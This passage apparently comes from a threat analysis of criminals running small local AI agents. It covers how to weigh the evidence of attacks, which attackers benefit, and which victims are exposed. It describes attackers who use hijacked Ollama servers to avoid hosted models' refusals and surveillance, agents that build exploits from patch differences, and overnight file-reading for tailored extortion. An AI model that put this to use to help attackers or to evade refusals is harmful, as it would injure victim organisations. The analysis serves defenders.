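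The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against very large numbers of attacks. This evidence is strongest for agents that install themselves on thousands of victims' machines, because they leave files of several gigabytes and a lot of traffic, and someone would probably have found a copy. It is weakest for agents that stay on the attacker's computer, which leave neither. It is moderate for agents that use hijacked servers, because the owners could see the requests but often aren't looking. SentinelOne and Censys, two security companies, spent 293 days studying such servers and could read the standing instructions on about a quarter of the models. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that 7.5% of these instructions could enable harmful activity, though this doesn't show that any attack took place.

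### Who gains most

Skilled groups that want to avoid surveillance probably gain the most from local agents at present. They can write the good harness and plan that small models need, and they have the most to lose if a provider reads their requests. They mainly gain privacy and save labour, since they already know how to break in. They could get much of the same benefit from a larger open-weight model on a rented server. A small model is the better choice when the work is simple, such as sorting stolen documents, and the group doesn't want even a hosting company involved.

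Beginners lack more of the necessary skills, so in principle they have more to gain. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning that matches this view, but it concerns AI in general. A beginner can use a hosted model without buying a graphics card, and a hosted model copes better than a small local one when something goes wrong. The main reason to look elsewhere is that hosted models refuse some requests. Hijacked servers can avoid both the refusals and the cost, and ready-made tools reduce the work of writing a harness. VOLTA-AUTODOXER already seems to be a product for resale, with slots for each customer's settings. Someone could sell beginners a similar product built around a small local model.

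An attacker can't use a hosted model on a network without internet access, so the alternative to a local agent there is a script. Scripts can be enough. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, worked on an isolated network without AI because its makers had studied the equipment beforehand. A local agent would help most when the attacker doesn't know what is inside and can't send new instructions. The attacker would still have to get several gigabytes onto the network and find a machine that can run them, which might be difficult in a factory full of old control computers. A local agent could add more per attack here than for the other two groups, but few attackers can get into such networks, and there is no known case of one using a local agent there.

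### Who is most exposed

Small organisations with little monitoring are the most vulnerable to a clumsy agent, and they also tend to install security updates late. Google's November 2026 report describes agents that compare software before and after an update, work out which flaw the update fixed and build an attack that exploits it. A similar automated framework, which ran without human involvement, was linked to activity against French websites, particularly in the media, entertainment and education industries. Google doesn't appear to have linked the framework to a local model, but an organisation that takes a month to update is exposed whichever model the attacker uses.

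Scripts can already break into many schools, dental practices and similar organisations, so a local agent would add harm mainly after the break-in. A gang has little reason to spend a day reading one such victim's files, but an agent could read them overnight for the price of the electricity and tailor the extortion to what it found.

People who run their own models are a newer group of victims. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that nearly half of the exposed servers supported tool use, which could let an intruder reach other systems as well as use up computing time. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so most owners need only restore that setting or put a login in front of the server.

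Owners of hijacked household devices usually lose little themselves and so have little reason to act. Much of the damage falls on other people, such as the operators of the websites that Kimwolf knocked offline. The average owner also can't easily tell that a TV box is infected, Krebs on Security reports, although Synthient has a web page where visitors can check whether their internet address was among those of Kimwolf-infected devices. An agent on such a device would therefore have more time than it would on an office computer.
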